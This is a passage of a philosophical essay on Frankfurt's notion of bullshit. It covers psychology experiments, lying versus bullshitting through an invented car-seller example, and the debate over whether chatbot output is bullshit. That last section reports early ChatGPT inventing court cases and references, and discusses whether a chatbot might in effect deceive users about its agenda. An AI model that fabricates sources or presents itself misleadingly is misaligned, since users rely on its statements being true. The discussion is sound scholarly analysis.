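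Petrocelli says his own group found that people judge bullshitting less harshly than lying. Cole, McIlwee and colleagues (2020) found in *That's BS!* that the judgment depends on the bullshitter's intentions. Their participants read short stories and rated the characters' warmth, competence and morality. They gave the worst ratings to liars and to bullshitters who meant harm. The 216 participants in Mtengwana's first study judged bullshitting less harshly than lying, but she could not reproduce this in a second study of 190.

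So people may be more lenient towards bullshit, but the effect is not reliable, and part of it may come from their assumptions about motives. People who hear that someone "bullshitted" may picture a man showing off in a bar, and they might be less forgiving of a seller who doesn't care whether the brakes work. This research is also only about how people judge bullshitters, not how they should.

### The pizza advertisement

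Petrocelli's "insidious bullshit hypothesis", which he credits to Frankfurt, is that people judge bullshitting less harshly than lying even though bullshit can do more harm. *Lies and bullshit* (Petrocelli, Seta and Seta, 2023) is the most direct test of whether bullshit can do more harm than lies to those who hear it.

Participants read an advertisement for an imaginary gluten-free pizza. Some then learned that the advertiser was a liar and others that he was a bullshitter, while a control group received no warning. The researchers measured attitudes to the pizza immediately and again after 14 days. They were looking for a sleeper effect, in which a message becomes more persuasive over time because people forget why they distrusted it sooner than they forget the message.

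They found the effect for both sources, so liars benefited from forgetting as well. But people who had heard that the advertiser was a bullshitter liked the pizza more at both times than people who had heard that he was a liar. After 14 days, the attitudes of those warned about a bullshitter did not differ significantly from those of the control group. That warning had influenced people less from the start, and the researchers did not find that it faded faster than the warning about the liar.

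Participants who discounted the liar's advertisement more heavily than the bullshitter's may have reasoned correctly. Suppose a buyer thinks there is an even chance that a car has been in an accident. If he asks a seller who knows the answer and always lies, and she says "No", he should conclude that it has. If he asks a seller who never checked, he learns nothing from her "No" and should still think the chance is even. He should therefore trust the bullshitter's answer more than the liar's.

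The final result is harder to defend. Two weeks later, people who knew that the praise for a pizza came from a bullshitter were apparently no less impressed by the pizza than people who had no reason to doubt the praise. They should have been less impressed, because a bullshitter's praise is no evidence that a pizza is good. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, but one may still exist.

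### Repeating what a bullshitter says

Petrocelli later studied repetition with Elijah Rice and Joseph Curran. People tend to believe a statement more after they have seen it several times, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to take in, and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth. Dolan (2026) describes their three experiments in *New psychology research reveals the insidious nature of bullshit*.

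In the first study, 204 students rated 42 statements, half of them false, that supposedly came from an average person, a liar or a bullshitter. They trusted the average person most and the liar least. This ranking makes sense if they expected a bullshitter to be right some of the time, so it is weak evidence about whether bullshit is especially dangerous.

The second experiment is more informative. In it, 293 students read 66 statements, some twice, and later rated the truth of 88, including new ones. The researchers told one group that the author had been instructed to include some obvious lies, and another that he had been instructed to include statements written with no regard for the truth. Half of the students received their warning before reading anything, and the other half only before the final ratings.

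An early warning weakened the effect of repetition in every group. A late warning also did so for the control group and the group who heard about lies, but the group who heard about bullshit went on believing repeated falsehoods. Petrocelli says the effect of repetition was stronger in that condition than in any other.

A bullshitter may be right, but that gives nobody a reason to believe his statements more on a second reading. So the buyer's reasoning on the car lot could explain some of the pizza results, but not this result. Perhaps people recheck what they have read for falsehoods when they see the word "lies", but don't know what to look for when they see "no regard for the truth".

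In the third experiment, the researchers told 318 students that exactly half of the statements were false, lies, or bullshit, depending on the group, and found the same pattern. Petrocelli regards this as a control for how many false statements people expected. The control is incomplete because bullshit can be true, so students told that half the statements were bullshit may have expected fewer to be false than students told that half were lies. This could have made them more trusting in general, but it would not explain why they trusted repeated statements in particular.

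Petrocelli points out that the statements were neutral trivia and that the experiments tested reactions to a description of the author, not to someone actually indifferent to truth. Most bullshitters also depend on hiding their indifference, as Frankfurt's does, but in these experiments participants were told about it. The late warning is the more realistic of the two, since people often find out only afterwards that a speaker had no idea what he was talking about. Petrocelli and his collaborators ran both the pizza and the repetition studies, so these also need independent replication.

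### What bullshitting does to the bullshitter

Frankfurt called bullshit a greater enemy of truth than lies because he worried that it weakens the speaker's own habit of attending to the facts, not because it might mislead hearers more. To test this, researchers would have to follow speakers over time, and none of these studies did. The students in the mathematics study, for example, answered the questions about fake concepts only once.

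Persuasive bullshitters have been found to be easier to mislead, as we would expect if Frankfurt were right. But Cassam's idea of epistemic insouciance would explain this equally well, since insouciant people would both talk and listen carelessly.

An experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could ask people to sell used cars in an online game, with each car's repair record one click away, and count how many sellers open the record before answering a buyer's question. This would come closer to measuring indifference than a questionnaire does, as long as sellers knew the record was there and could open it freely. The researchers could also pay some sellers for each sale and others for each accurate answer, then have everyone play a second game that rewards accuracy. This would show whether sellers who had got used to not looking still didn't look.

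## Is bullshitting a worse wrong than lying?

Frankfurt remarks that bullshit is a greater enemy of the truth than lies are. This is a different claim from saying that bullshitting is morally worse than lying, though readers often take him to mean that. Someone who never reads a newspaper may lose touch with the facts faster than someone who reads one every day and lies about its contents, but only the liar has wronged anybody.

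Bullshitting could be a different wrong from lying without being a worse one, just as trespassing is different from burglary but not worse. The answer may also depend on how much speech we compare. We could compare one "No" said without checking whether it is true with one lie, a habitual bullshitter with a habitual liar, or a trade in which everybody bullshits with one in which everybody lies. The scale may matter because an act that does little harm once, such as dropping a bottle on a beach, can do a lot of harm when everyone does it.

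### Frankfurt's case

Frankfurt was mainly thinking about habits. Discussing the father's advice to bullshit one's way through, he says we should compare a lie with a "program" of producing as much bullshit as the circumstances require, rather than with a single piece of bullshit. His main argument, that bullshitting weakens the habit of attending to the facts more than lying does, is also about what people do repeatedly. A car salesman who lies knows which cars have been in accidents and could start telling buyers tomorrow, while one who bullshits would first have to get into the habit of checking.

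Frankfurt says little in *On Bullshit* about why indifference to truth matters, and he wrote *On Truth* (2006) partly to explain it. He argues that a society needs a great deal of reliable information to do well, since engineers who get the facts wrong build bad bridges and doctors who get them wrong lose patients. He also argues that people learn who they are by running into facts they can't change by wishing. Someone who stops caring about the facts therefore risks losing her sense of who she is.

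In his 2002 reply to Cohen, Frankfurt wrote that civilised life depends on institutions that respect the difference between true and false. When bullshit and people's easy acceptance of it weaken that respect, he wrote, "an indispensable human treasure is squandered". If a clerk at a land registry forges ten deeds, an investigator can correct them, and the registry can still establish who owns each house. If the clerks instead write down whatever name comes to mind, the registry largely stops being a record of ownership, and correcting individual entries won't repair it.

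This is a strong case, but it is mostly about speakers and institutions. When *On Truth* discusses the people being addressed, its most vivid passages are about lies. Frankfurt says that a liar tries to make his victim live in a world the liar has invented, and that lies are meant, "in a very real way, to make us crazy". He adds that discovering a friend's lie shakes our confidence in ourselves, because we had trusted the friend without thinking about it. He gives no comparable account of what bullshitters do to their victims.

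He also thinks Kant and Montaigne exaggerated the damage that lying does to society, because people tell an enormous number of lies and social life goes on. But if that is a good reason to be calm about lying, it should also be a reason to be calm about bullshit, which he thinks is very common.

### A hundred cars

An invented example helps show how the two wrongs could differ. Suppose half of all used cars have been in an accident. Kay, Una and Connie each sell 100 cars, and every buyer asks about accidents and believes the answer. Kay and Una always say no, but Kay has read all the repair records and Una has read none. Connie has read them all and always says the opposite of the truth, even when this loses her a sale.

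| Seller | Buyers left with a false belief, out of 100 | What a buyer who knows her habit learns from her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Kay, who knows and always says "No" | 50 | Nothing |
| Una, who never checks and always says "No" | 50 | Nothing |
| Connie, who always says the opposite of the truth | 100 | Whether the car has been in an accident |

The last column follows from a short calculation. Before the buyer asks, the chance of an accident is one half. Kay would say "No" whether or not there had been one, so her answer can't change that figure:

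P(accident | "No") = P("No" | accident) × P(accident) ÷ P("No") = 1 × 0.5 ÷ 1 = 0.5

The same is true of Una, but a buyer who knows Connie's habit can reverse her answer, which makes her the best seller for that buyer even though she is the worst for a trusting one. If only one car in ten had been in an accident, Kay and Una would each mislead ten of the hundred buyers, and Connie would still mislead all of them.

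Kay and Una harm their buyers equally, since the buyers hear the same answer and drive away in the same cars. Any moral difference must therefore lie in the women themselves or in how they affect other people. They also cause the same distrust as long as nobody finds out what they knew, because a disappointed buyer can tell his friends only that he got a false answer.

Counting wrongs doesn't settle the matter either. Kay lies about only 50 of the 100 cars, because she believes her "No" when a car is sound. Una bullshits about all 100. If one piece of bullshit were as bad as one lie, Una would have done twice as much wrong as Kay, which seems hard to believe. But Kay would have said "No" about the sound cars even if they had been faulty, so she was bullshitting about those too if the test is whether a speaker would have said the same thing regardless of the truth.

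In the example, Kay and Una also say the same thing, whereas in real life Kay could use what she knows. She might admit to the accident when the steering is dangerous and deny it when the damage was only a dent. Or she might sell the most dangerous cars to the buyers least likely to notice. Una can't do either, because she doesn't have that knowledge.

### Intending a falsehood and risking one

Kay and Una differ most obviously in what they intend. Kay intends the buyer of a damaged car to believe something she knows is false, while Una intends him to believe that there was no accident, whether or not there was one.

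Kant's ethics seems to explain why Kay's intention is so bad. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he considers a man who borrows money by promising to repay it when he doesn't intend to. The lender cannot agree to this, because the plan works only if he doesn't know about it, so the borrower is using him merely as a means. Similarly, Kay takes over her buyer's own decision by giving him a false reason.

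However, Una's buyer could not agree to her plan either. If she told him she would say "No" without looking, her answer would be useless to Una. And in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant writes that someone who does not believe what he tells another has "even less worth than if he were a mere thing". That describes Una as well as Kay, because Una doesn't believe her "No". So Kant gives a good reason to condemn bullshitting, but not much reason to think it a lesser wrong than lying.

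Those who think lying is worse can appeal instead to the difference between intention and recklessness. We usually blame a driver who aims at a pedestrian more than one who shuts his eyes at a crossing, and Una is more like the driver who shuts his eyes. But Kay, an ordinary liar who only wants a sale, isn't much like the driver who takes aim. She differs from Una because she knows the buyer's belief will be false, while Una knows only that there is an even chance it will be.

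That seems to make Kay's act somewhat worse in a single sale, but the difference shrinks over a hundred sales. If Una knows how common accidents are, she can be as sure as Kay that many of her buyers will leave with a false belief, though she won't know which ones.

The English law of fraud largely treats lying and bullshitting alike. In *Derry v Peek* (1889), the House of Lords held that a false statement is fraudulent if the speaker makes it knowing that it is false, without believing it, or recklessly, not caring whether it is true. Una meets the last two descriptions. This doesn't prove that the two wrongs are morally equal, since courts also have a practical reason to treat them alike. If only knowing falsehood counted as fraud, sellers could avoid liability by not checking whether their claims were true.

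Andrew Johnson, quoted by Cova, calls bullshit "culpable intellectual negligence". The description is too mild for Una, because people can be negligent without realising it, and she knows she hasn't looked. It fits the parent who sincerely believes what she has read online about vaccines.

In *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012), Jennifer Saul argues that lying is not in general worse than misleading. In her example, George wants to kill Frieda, who has a deadly peanut allergy, so he cooks her dinner in peanut oil. When she asks whether he put any peanuts in, he truthfully says he didn't. His answer is no better than a lie would have been. Saul thinks a preference for misleading over lying may reflect something about a person's character, but doesn't usually make the act any better.

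Saul isn't discussing bullshit here, but we can apply her method to it by keeping the motive and the outcome the same. Suppose one waiter knows that the kitchen uses peanut oil, and another has never asked. Because they want to take Frieda's order, both tell her that the dish is safe. Both hope she will be fine, and in each case she dies. Most people would probably judge the first waiter more harshly, since he couldn't tell himself that the dish might be safe. But they would hardly call the second waiter's answer a minor lapse. Unlike the choice between lying and misleading, the choice between lying and bullshitting seems to affect how bad an act is, though the effect is smaller when the bullshitter takes a large and obvious risk.

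### What is left of the speaker's credibility

Kay and Una may also affect other people differently once someone finds out what they were doing. In *Liar!*, Webber (2013) argues that we should condemn lying most, bullshit assertion less and misleading least, because each damages the speaker's credibility differently. On this account, we can trust a misleader to assert only what she believes, and a bullshitter not to assert what she believes to be false, but we can't trust a liar at all. Webber (2023) adds that this matters because people constantly need to rely on one another for information, and that the damage depends on how important the information is in the context.

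His ranking is persuasive in the case of misleaders. *Bullshit Assertion* (Kotzee 2019) retells Webber's example of a BBC interview in which Jeremy Paxman asked the politician Michael Howard 12 times whether he had threatened to overrule the head of the prison service. Howard kept evading the question with answers such as "I did not over-rule Derek Lewis". Viewers learned that they couldn't trust what he implied, but they could still trust what he literally said.

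It is less clear that we can trust a bullshitter not to assert what she believes to be false. Webber credits Una with this restraint, but she has avoided such assertions only because she has no beliefs about the cars. If a mechanic showed her a repair bill, she would have no reason of her own to change her answer, since on Frankfurt's account a bullshitter doesn't treat the falsity of a statement as a reason against making it. Webber's argument works better for people who will make things up but won't contradict what they know. Even so, their restraint doesn't help a buyer much if they know nothing about the car.

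Webber is also too hard on liars. Kay lies about accidents because she gains by it. If the buyer asks her which local garage is honest, and she has no stake in the answer, she may well know and will probably tell him the truth. Una may give him the first name that comes into her head. We can use a liar's motives to judge when to distrust her, but it is harder to guess which subjects a bullshitter has bothered to learn about.

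According to Kotzee, Webber also points out that people condemn liars more harshly than bullshitters, which we would not expect if Frankfurt were right. But people may be mistaken about which does more harm, a possibility that Petrocelli, Seta and Seta tested with their pizza advertisement.

### The same broken promise

Perhaps neither wrong is worse, because they are the same wrong. If an assertion is like a warranty, Kay and Una both gave a warranty they had no right to give. Kotzee lists four rules that philosophers have proposed for assertion: people should assert only what is true, only what they believe, only what they have good reason to believe, or only what they know. The table applies each rule to Kay, Una, and an honest seller who relies on a faulty record.

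| Rule: assert only what … | Kay, damaged car | Una, damaged car | Una, sound car | Honest seller with a faulty record, damaged car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is true | Breaks it | Breaks it | Keeps it | Breaks it |
| you believe | Breaks it | Breaks it | Breaks it | Keeps it |
| you have good reason to believe | Breaks it | Breaks it | Breaks it | Keeps it |
| you know | Breaks it | Breaks it | Breaks it | Breaks it |

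Kay and Una break the same rules when the car is damaged. If the wrong is only that of breaking the rule, bullshitting is not a separate wrong. Una's answer also breaks three of the rules when the car is sound, which fits the feeling that she has let the buyer down even if he was not harmed.

Seana Shiffrin's *Speech Matters* (2014) supports a similar conclusion. Shiffrin thinks lying is wrong mainly because it misuses the means by which people let each other know what they think, not because it deceives. People can't see into each other's minds, so they depend on sincere speech for this knowledge, and without it they could neither cooperate nor develop morally. Una misuses speech in this way when she presents "No" as her belief, knowing that it isn't. Shiffrin therefore counts speakers like Una as liars. Bullshit of this kind is a type of lying on Shiffrin's view, so it makes little sense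 to ask whether it is worse than lying.

This doesn't cover every bullshitter. A seller who vaguely believes the car is fine, but would have said so whatever she believed, is not misrepresenting her belief. She breaks the rule about good reasons, and she lets the buyer assume that her belief played some part in her answer.

Kotzee thinks bullshit corrupts assertion in a different way from lying. On his account, a liar passes on definite but false information, while a bullshitter only pretends to pass on information. In one of his examples, a student has an offer from a rival university, and his professor remarks that rumours about it were going around at a conference and that he "of all people" should think hard before accepting. She has no idea whether the rumours are true, and she doesn't mind which alarming conclusion he draws as long as the rival looks bad.

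The professor does seem to have wronged the student in a way a liar would not. A lie about the university would have given the student something definite to check, but he can't check a hint that could mean five different things. Una's "No" is as definite as Kay's, though, so only some bullshit has this extra fault.

### Accuracy and sincerity

The philosopher Bernard Williams offers a clearer way to tell the two women apart. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), he describes two virtues that people need in order to share what they know. Accuracy is the disposition to take trouble to form true beliefs, and sincerity is the disposition to say what one believes. Williams imagines a simple society whose members pool information because each is placed to see things that others can't. They need one another to look carefully and report honestly.

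Kay has accuracy, at least about cars, but lacks sincerity. The man who trusts his gut over the experts has sincerity but lacks accuracy. Una lacks both, since she hasn't tried to find out about the car and presents herself as believing something she doesn't.

The bullshitter fails in two ways and the liar in only one, but that doesn't necessarily make the bullshitter worse. A surgeon who is both late and rude, for example, is better than one who operates drunk. Kay's accuracy also doesn't help the buyer while she keeps the facts to herself. A lookout who sees a fire and tells the village that all is well helps it no more than one who fell asleep, and many people would say that he behaved much worse. Kay's accuracy does mean that she can still tell the truth later, if she changes her mind or someone makes her.

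Williams also warned against making a fetish of assertion, as people do when they carefully avoid stating falsehoods but are happy to deceive in other ways. This is a problem for anyone who thinks that the whole wrong lies in breaking a rule about assertion. The seller who answers a question about accidents by mentioning an inspection breaks none of the four rules, but the buyer still has grounds for complaint.

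### Whether the habit spreads

Frankfurt's worry about habits is a better argument that bullshit is worse, but it works only if carelessness about truth on one subject spreads to others. Reitsma distinguishes local indifference to truth from global indifference. Edwina, who worked on the weight-loss commercial without asking whether the pill was any good, might still care deeply about baseball statistics or constitutional law.

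Reitsma finds this rather far-fetched. Someone who wants to bullshit effectively has to know what her audience will find plausible, so she has a strong reason to keep paying attention to some of the facts. He is also surprised that Frankfurt's main argument seems to be about prudence, since a person who can no longer tell what is true is mostly a danger to herself. He allows that her false beliefs may harm others too, and says he knows people somewhat like this.

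His first objection works against the idea that bullshitters become generally stupid, but it is less reassuring about the subjects on which people depend on them. Una may become an excellent judge of faces while knowing less about cars every year, and her buyers ask her about cars. Even if her indifference affected only her knowledge of cars, it could still harm the buyers who rely on that knowledge.

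Reitsma also doubts that bullshitters can easily avoid lying. If a buyer asks Una whether she has checked, she will realise that she hasn't, and if she says yes, she will be telling an ordinary lie about herself. Habitual deceivers probably lie and bullshit all the time, which makes it hard to say which habit caused the harm.

Reitsma also argues that bullshitters are harder to expose. He has in mind people who deceive by insinuation and can protest that they never said it. Una did say it, but she can claim that she made an honest mistake, and there is no repair bill in her desk to show otherwise. Reitsma concludes that bullshitters bear more responsibility for the time and effort that everyone else has to spend being wary. He adds that it makes sense to punish wrongs more severely when they are hard to detect. That may be good policy, but it doesn't show that the acts themselves are worse,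 since dumping rubbish at night is the same offence as dumping it by day, even though it is harder to detect.

### Letting some of it pass

Frankfurt left his readers to explain why people forgive bullshit more readily than lies, but he suggested that they may be less inclined to take it as a personal affront. Kay's buyer can complain that she knew the truth and set out to deceive him. Una didn't single out her buyer in that way, but he might reasonably be insulted that she didn't think him worth the effort of checking the record.

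Scott Kimbrough gives a more generous explanation in *On Letting It Slide* (2006). He thinks people tolerate bullshit because they can't do without it, and his main example is politeness. Beck (2007), in *On Bullshit, Psychology, and Theology, Part 3*, illustrates the idea with a wife who asks her husband whether she looks fat. The husband thinks she has gained a few pounds, but he says no, as he always would. Beck concludes that he is bullshitting and not lying, because his answer has nothing to do with how she looks.

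By that reasoning, Kay isn't lying either, since she always says no too. It would be better to say the husband is both lying and bullshitting, if he is asserting anything at all. His answer is harmless for a different reason. His wife presumably knows he would always say no, so, like the buyer who knows Kay's habit, she isn't misled about her weight. She may have wanted reassurance more than information. If she were asking because she had noticed a sudden swelling and was wondering whether to see a doctor, the same "No" could be a serious wrong.

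Kimbrough quotes the legal scholar William Ian Miller, who says that politeness is openly fake and saves people a good deal of pain. But if the fakery is open, nobody is hiding an indifference to truth, and it is doubtful that anyone is inviting others to rely on what they say. Frankfurt could therefore accept polite formulas without taking back anything he said about bullshit.

Beck also tries to excuse Nick Saban, who was coaching the Miami Dolphins in 2006 when reporters asked whether he was going to the University of Alabama. Saban said, "I'm not going to be the Alabama coach," and took the job days after the season ended. He later complained that people had asked him questions he shouldn't have to answer, and said "no comment" would have become a big story and unsettled his team. Beck thinks listeners should have known they would get only bullshit.

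The comparison with politeness is poor. Saban needed people to believe his answer, because if everyone had seen through it, it would have unsettled the team as much as "no comment". One of Beck's readers replied that Saban was a liar and could have refused to answer and gone on to talk about the next game.

Some bullshit is excusable even when the hearer believes it. Cova discusses an example in which someone tells a critically injured person that help is on its way, without knowing whether it is. Cova calls this bullshit, but few people would blame the speaker. Most people would probably be nearly as forgiving if he knew that no help was coming and lied to comfort the injured person. His reason for speaking excuses him, as does the injured person having no decision to make that depends on whether help is coming. Both considerations would excuse a lie just as well, so our tolerance of kind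 bullshit doesn't show that bullshitting is the lesser wrong.

### When everyone does it

The example of the hundred cars shows that a familiar argument, repeated by Kotzee, isn't quite right. The argument is that lying depends on honesty, because a lie works only when most people tell the truth most of the time, and if everyone always lied, there would be no point in listening to anyone. But in a town where every seller was like Connie, buyers would soon learn to reverse the answers and would be well informed. The answers would be worthless in a town full of Kays, and equally so in a town full of Unas.

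The two towns would still differ in how easily the truth could come out. The Kays have read the repair records, so an inspector could demand them, a court could question the sellers, or an employee with a bad conscience could talk. If no seller has ever looked at a record, there is much less for an inspector to find, and the garages may eventually stop keeping records that nobody reads. Nobody would then have the truth, whereas a liar only conceals it from others. This is probably the best argument for Frankfurt's claim about institutions.

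However, liars who fear exposure have a reason to destroy or forge records. A missing record leaves a later buyer ignorant, while a forged one misleads him even if he is careful and the seller is honest. Whether liars or bullshitters leave more of the truth discoverable depends on how well other people protect the evidence.

Cova thinks that philosophers have misidentified what makes bullshit dangerous. If bullshit is whatever people say when they are indifferent to truth, he argues, then it is only a symptom, and the real problem is the indifference. It is hard to say what is wrong with the bullshit itself, which may be true and useful. He prefers to define a bullshit claim as one that seems to make an interesting contribution but turns out to make a much less interesting one when a minimally competent person looks more closely. People enjoy such claims only as long as they don't look closely,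 so they have a reason not to investigate and to resent anyone who does. A lie needn't have this effect, because a good lie is often dull. Cova's example is an unfaithful husband who says he had lunch with Bob from accounting.

On this account, bullshit can cause indifference to truth as well as result from it. That would help Frankfurt's case, but the account applies to impressive claims, not to an answer like Una's, which nobody would enjoy for its own sake.

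Cova also observes that bullshit can spread among people who care about the truth. Professors who dislike exaggeration still write glowing letters of reference, because a student with a sober letter will lose the job to a student with a glowing one. Each letter does little harm by itself, and a professor may owe her student a glowing one. But as readers learn to discount the praise, "excellent" comes to mean "average", and an honest writer who calls an average student average does him an injustice.

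A professor who invents a prize for her student does something worse than any of these letter-writers. But a hiring committee can check whether the student won the prize, and can stop trusting the professor if he didn't. It has no such remedy when every letter-writer calls the candidate one of the best students they have ever taught.

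## Is chatbot output bullshit rather than lies or hallucinations?

Suppose a buyer asks the chatbot on a car dealer's website whether a certain car has been in an accident. The chatbot has no access to the repair records, but it answers no. If that answer is false, an engineer would probably call it a hallucination, and an angry buyer might call it a lie.

Three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, rejected both "lies" and "hallucinations" in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). They argue that chatbots produce bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, even when their answers are true. The paper had been read more than 400,000 times when Times Higher Education interviewed them that year, and several philosophers have since published replies.

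### How a language model produces text

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that developers train on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. The program handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the conversation so far, it calculates a probability for each token that could come next, picks one of the more probable ones in most cases, and adds it to the text. It repeats this until the reply is complete. During training, the program predicts the next token in text that people have written, and an automatic procedure adjusts its internal numbers to make the correct token more probable. Developers usually train it further on examples of good answers and ratings of answers, so that it answers a question instead of, say, continuing with more questions.

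A setting called the temperature controls how large a part chance plays. Suppose a model has to continue "The capital of France is" and, at a temperature of 1, gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and "Lyon" 0.1. (A real model would be much surer of Paris.) At a temperature of 2, the program in effect takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

P("Paris") = √0.9 ÷ (√0.9 + √0.1) = 0.75

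"Lyon" now comes up one time in four instead of one in ten. Nothing in the calculation checks which answer is true. "Paris" is more probable because people write it far more often in that position, though they write it because Paris is the capital.

### From "hallucination" to "bullshit"

Researchers working on language processing and image enhancement used the word "hallucination" as early as the 1980s, according to an essay in the magazine Undark, and in 2015 journalists used it for the dreamlike pictures made by Google's DeepDream program. Today it usually means a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. The philosopher Jeremy Wyatt quotes a similar 2025 definition from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in *Output first*, a talk on this debate.

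Bergstrom and Ogbunu (2023) argued in their Undark essay, *ChatGPT Isn't 'Hallucinating.' It's Bullshitting*, that a chatbot that confidently states false facts is bullshitting, not breaking down or hallucinating. Other writers had made similar remarks soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Hicks and colleagues later developed the idea into a detailed argument in the Glasgow paper.

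In "ChatGPT is bullshit", Hicks, Humphries and Slater reject the word "lying" because a liar has to believe her statement is false, and they see little reason to think ChatGPT has beliefs it is trying to share or hide.

They object to the term "hallucination" for two main reasons. A person who hallucinates seems to perceive something that isn't there, but a language model doesn't perceive anything. Hallucinating is also usually a departure from normal perception, whereas a model produces false statements in the same way as true ones. In the example of the French capital, the same sampling process can produce either "Paris" or "Lyon".

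Hicks and colleagues are mostly worried about how "hallucination" is understood by investors, policymakers and the public, who rely on such metaphors because they don't know how the systems work. The objections to the word would matter less if it had become a technical term that nobody takes literally, as "virus" has among engineers who talk about computers.

### The argument step by step

Their case for calling ChatGPT's output bullshit runs roughly as follows.

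1. Developers designed ChatGPT to produce text that reads as though a person wrote it, not to produce true text.
2. If ChatGPT has no intentions, it does not intend to convey truths.
3. If it does have intentions, they match its design, so it intends to be convincing and not to convey truths.
4. Anything that produces statements without intending to convey truths is indifferent to whether they are true.
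5. Statements that come from something indifferent to their truth are bullshit.

It follows that all of ChatGPT's statements are bullshit, including the correct ones. Hicks and colleagues accept that a model will be right more often than chance, because people write more truths than falsehoods, which makes true sentences more likely continuations. They compare the model to a human bullshitter, who includes some truth to be more convincing.

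Their evidence for the first step is now dated, because it comes from the systems of 2022 and 2023. A lawyer filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. Researchers who asked it to support its claims about biology got five references to papers that did not exist, with catalogue numbers belonging to unrelated papers. When users questioned a false claim, ChatGPT often produced further false claims to support it. Connecting ChatGPT to Wolfram Alpha, a program that does mathematics, brought only a moderate improvement.

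The fifth step depends on what counts as bullshit. Hicks and colleagues define bullshit as any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to its truth. They call it hard bullshit if the speaker intends to mislead the audience about her agenda, and soft bullshit if she doesn't. Hard bullshit therefore meets both conditions in Frankfurt's essay, while soft bullshit meets only the indifference condition.

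Hicks and colleagues think Frankfurt needs the category of soft bullshit because some of his own examples, such as Pascal's remark about the dog, don't involve deception about the speaker's agenda. Frankfurt also mentions advertisements suggesting that Marlboro smokers were as brave as cowboys, and the advertisers probably weren't pretending to believe this. Hicks and colleagues also argue that indifference to truth is dangerous with or without such deception. Someone who talks for the sake of talking can fill a conversation with unreliable claims just as well as someone who hides what she is doing.

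### Rocks and speaking clocks

A rock doesn't care about truth either, and Hicks and colleagues agree that calling a rock a bullshitter would be absurd. They reply that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces meaningful sentences that look like statements of fact. A book can contain bullshit but doesn't produce it, and although a pen or a dictionary can help someone to bullshit, nobody designed either one to make bullshit more convincing.

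This deals with rocks, but the fourth step still fails. A speaking clock, the telephone service that reads out the time, produces meaningful sentences that look like statements of fact. It has no intentions, so it doesn't intend to convey truths. The fourth step then implies that it is indifferent to truth, and the fifth implies that everything it tells callers is bullshit. But nobody would say that about a clock that gives the right time.

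Hicks and colleagues could answer that engineers built the clock to be accurate and ChatGPT to be convincing. That is a sensible answer, but it makes the difference depend on what their makers designed them to do, so they would have to give up the claim that a system without intentions is automatically a soft bullshitter.

But "indifferent to truth" can mean two things. It can mean having no concern for truth, which applies to the clock, the chatbot and the rock. It can also mean producing statements that don't depend on what is true. That doesn't apply to the clock, because its announcements change with the time. The car seller who never checks is indifferent in both senses, so the difference is easy to overlook. Hicks and colleagues show that ChatGPT is indifferent in the first sense if it has no mind, but this doesn't justify a warning about relying on its answers unless it is also indifferent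 in the second.

The third step has a similar gap, because aiming to be convincing can require getting things right. Cova's scientist checks his evidence because only a true theory will win him the Nobel Prize. Similarly, if the people who rate a model's answers know the subject, training will tend to favour correct answers. If they can't tell a real court case from an invented one, training may favour whichever looks better. The argument is therefore strongest for claims that neither the raters nor the users are likely to check.

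The first step also fits later systems less well. Hicks and colleagues knew that OpenAI planned to train its models to reason step by step. They doubted that this would completely solve the problem, or that the result would still be a large language model rather than some broader kind of AI. If they were right about the second point, their argument may not apply to some systems now called chatbots. *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, a University of Kent post about a research project, still repeats the comparison with Frankfurt's bullshitter for models including Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude.

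### Could a chatbot be hiding something?

Hicks and colleagues are confident that ChatGPT produces soft bullshit. They argue more tentatively that it also produces hard bullshit, which would require it to have something like an intention to deceive people about what it is doing.

Hicks and colleagues base one of their arguments on function. Some philosophers explain what a thing is for by how it came to exist. Hearts are for pumping blood, for example, because animals whose hearts pumped well survived. On this view, selection can give a thing a kind of purpose that nobody consciously intended. Hicks and colleagues say that ChatGPT developed through a process much like artificial selection, which favoured text that seemed human. If the resulting function counts as an intention, ChatGPT intends to pass for an ordinary conversation partner with beliefs and an agenda, although it often has no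 agenda.

Their other argument uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which we treat a system as having beliefs and desires because that helps us predict what it will do. For example, someone playing against a chess computer might reasonably assume that it wants to protect its queen. Hicks and colleagues say that we will predict ChatGPT badly if we assume that it wants to tell the truth or that it has perceived things that aren't there, and better if we assume that it is trying to seem like a person. ChatGPT invented a reference with a plausible title, as a person might do to seem well read.

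Both arguments are weaker for a chatbot that identifies itself as a program. A buyer who knows she is talking to software can't be deceived into thinking it is a person, though she may still wrongly assume that it has looked up the car's history. The intentional stance also gives different results for different systems. If we could best predict a chatbot's answers by assuming that it is trying to get its sums right, Dennett's method would give us a reason to credit it with that aim.

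Hicks and colleagues accept that these arguments depend on controversial views about the mind. They add that even if the program has no intentions, somebody usually intends to deceive the reader.

### The user as the bullshitter

They are thinking of people such as a student who hands in an essay written by ChatGPT. In their view, someone who cared about accuracy would not use a program notorious for making up sources. The student does care about some things, and would not hand in a recipe for Bakewell tarts if she had asked for an essay on the philosophy of science. She wants the marker to think that an interested and attentive person wrote the essay, but she doesn't mind whether it is true.

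This makes the student a bullshitter, whether or not the program is one. Hicks and colleagues compare her to a student who fills an essay with impressive words from a thesaurus. The essay may be bullshit, but the thesaurus isn't a bullshitter. They think ChatGPT is more than such a tool, because it composes the sentences itself, but less than a human bullshitter, who can decide on her own to bullshit. They therefore call it a "bullshit machine".

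The argument about users doesn't cover everyone who uses a chatbot. A student who checks every claim before handing in her essay may be cheating, but she isn't indifferent to truth. The buyer on the dealer's website isn't indifferent either, since he wants to know whether the car has been in an accident. In his case, the dealer is behaving most like a bullshitter, because he let a program answer questions about accidents without giving it the repair records. If the dealer doesn't care whether the answers are true as long as they sell cars, he is much like the seller who never checked.

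### Checking before answering

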